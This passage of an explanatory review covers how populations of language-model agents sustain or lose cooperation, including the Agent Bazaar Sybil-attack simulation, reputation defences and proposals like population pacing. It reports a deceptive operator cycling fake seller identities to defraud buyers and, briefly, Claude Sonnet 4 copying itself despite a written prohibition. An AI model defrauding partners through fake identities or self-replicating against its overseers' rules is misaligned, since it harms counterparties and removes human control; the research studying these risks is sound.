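Every model used rewards more than punishments, whereas people in an earlier experiment with the same design punished more than they rewarded. At high reasoning effort, o3-mini came closest to using both equally. It earned 37 tokens per round, less than it would have earned if everyone had contributed nothing and nobody had punished. Each token spent on punishment destroys four tokens in total, so frequent punishment can lose a group more tokens than it gains from the cooperation that punishment protects. The results for o3-mini at high reasoning effort and for o1-preview each come from a single run, and all these models date from early 2025 or before.

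Neither SanctSim nor the fishing study with language models copied agents according to their payoffs. Both tested whether a fixed group of agents could maintain cooperation, but not whether enforcement would survive if agents that left it to others earned more and were copied more often.

### One actor with many identities

Fines and bad reputations work only if an agent that misbehaves cannot come back under another name. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes a market without lasting identities, where an agent with a good reputation can either stay honest and keep earning, or cheat the customers who trust it, give up its reputation and pay to build a new identity.

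Suppose an agent's reputation is worth 1,000 in future profits, and the agent could gain 300 by cheating. Cheating would lose it money if it could never replace its identity, but would net it 200 if it could build an equally trusted one for 100. Copying makes replacement cheap because a new copy is as skilled as the old one from its first day. One actor can also run many identities at once and have them praise each other, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack.

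In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) simulated such an attack in a used-car market with twelve sellers and twelve buyers, all language models. One deceptive operator ran some of the seller identities and advertised poor cars as good ones, each time in a different writing style. Buyers saw each seller's reputation, the share of positive votes among its last ten. When a deceptive identity's reputation fell below 0.3, the operator replaced it with a new one that started at 0.8.

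With three false sellers, fraud accounted for less than 5% of market revenue. With nine, it accounted for 10% to 17%, depending on which model the buyers used. Buyers therefore avoided most of the fraud even when three-quarters of the sellers were false. But they also made fewer purchases, with bids falling from about ten per step to six. Part of that drop may be because the number of honest sellers fell from nine to three.

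Honest sellers kept nearly perfect reputation scores while false sellers averaged 0.4 to 0.5, but buyers did not use the difference consistently. When Karten and colleagues told Gemini buyers to compare each car's price, description and seller reputation, fraudulent revenue fell by about 30% in a market with six false sellers. They also trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, in markets where the number of false sellers grew as the model got better at detecting them. They report that it outperformed all the larger models they evaluated.

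The experimenters built the deceptive operator into the market, so the results measure how much damage such an operator can do, not how often one would appear. They ran each setting three times. The simulation also shows why bad reviews may fail to select against fraud. The operator can retire an identity and keep using the same methods under a new name. Starting newcomers at a lower reputation would make this less profitable, but it would also penalise honest new sellers.

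Researchers have proposed several defences:

- *Anduin* (2026) calculates reputation from payments that buyers have already made, without relying on voluntary reviews. It uses 157 days of payment records from x402, the largest marketplace for AI agents, and aims to make faking a reputation costly. Counting payments would not be enough, since an operator can pay itself.
- *AgentValve* (2026) limits payments by how much trust agents have extended to each other. If honest agents have extended trust worth 100 units to a fraudster, the limit stays at 100 whether the fraudster runs ten identities or ten thousand. The method caps the loss but does not stop honest agents from trusting the wrong partner.
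- *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes that every agent must have a verified legal owner before it can enter a market, including agents that other agents create. Agents could also deposit money that they would lose if they misbehaved.

The last proposal addresses a problem that the others leave open, which is that the owner of an agent that exploits its trading partners usually has good reason to copy it. If the owner has to pay for the damage, exploitation no longer makes the agent worth copying. But the proposal is untested, and it would not affect agents that run on stolen computers. *Anduin* also raises the objection that a credential identifies an agent's owner without showing whether the agent's service is any good.

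### Controlling which agents people copy

An operator can also stop defection from spreading by changing how agents are copied. Suppose one company runs all the research agents and copies them according to the average payoff of each pair. Two cooperators score 3 each, a cooperator and a defector score 2.5 each, and two defectors score 1 each. Cooperating now gives the higher score whatever the partner does. If 10% of a large, randomly mixed population defect, their share falls to 8.1% in the next generation. It would rise to 16% if agents were copied according to their individual payoffs.

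Copying agents based on their joint score keeps defection from spreading only if whoever decides what to copy cares about both agents. Two competing firms would each still copy the agent that earned them more. A marketplace or regulator that controlled copying could apply the joint score to both, but it would also need to include the effects on outsiders. Otherwise, it would favour pairs of sellers that kept prices high together.

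No study has directly tested central control as a safeguard against defection among language-model agents. Central control protects only the traits that the copying rule takes into account, as the collapse of accuracy in the token market showed. In the Shanghai replication tests, Claude Sonnet 4 kept copying itself despite a written prohibition, so such prohibitions may not provide control. A technical limit on starting new agents would be harder to ignore.

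Harris proposes copying agents according to objective tests, which would at least stop rewarding them for deceiving human judges. The proposal rests on mathematics and has no experimental support. Harris also finds that with locked copies and limited fitness, the population's expected usefulness to people approaches that of the fittest programs, provided that average usefulness changes smoothly with fitness and stays within limits. This guarantee fails if rare programs can do unlimited harm, because even a tiny share of them can outweigh the benefits of all the others. Even where the guarantee holds, the fittest programs may not be very useful if the tests measure the wrong thing. For example, a research agent that cheats its partners could get full marks on a test of how well it serves its employer.

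Crawley and Tanaka propose controlling the number of agents as well. Their method, which they call population pacing, would have developers run gradually larger populations in controlled environments, estimate the size above which a population could sustain its own growth, and keep deployments below it. Developers would repeat the estimate for each new generation of models. Crawley and Tanaka also call for "ecological red teaming", which tests whether a population can add members faster than it loses them. Most existing tests of agent groups keep the number of agents fixed.

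They have not tried either proposal, and reliable measurements could require running many agents. In their worked example, a joint attempt to add agents succeeds 10% of the time with 16 agents and 15.6% of the time with 100. A laboratory would need about 550 attempts at each size to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, by a standard statistical calculation. The attempts with 100 agents would mean running about 55,000 agents in total.

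Population pacing alone would not prevent defection, because exploitation can spread in a population of constant size. Agents that cooperate in a small trial may also stop when the group grows and each has less reason to contribute, so developers would need to use the same tests to measure defection as well as capability at each new size.
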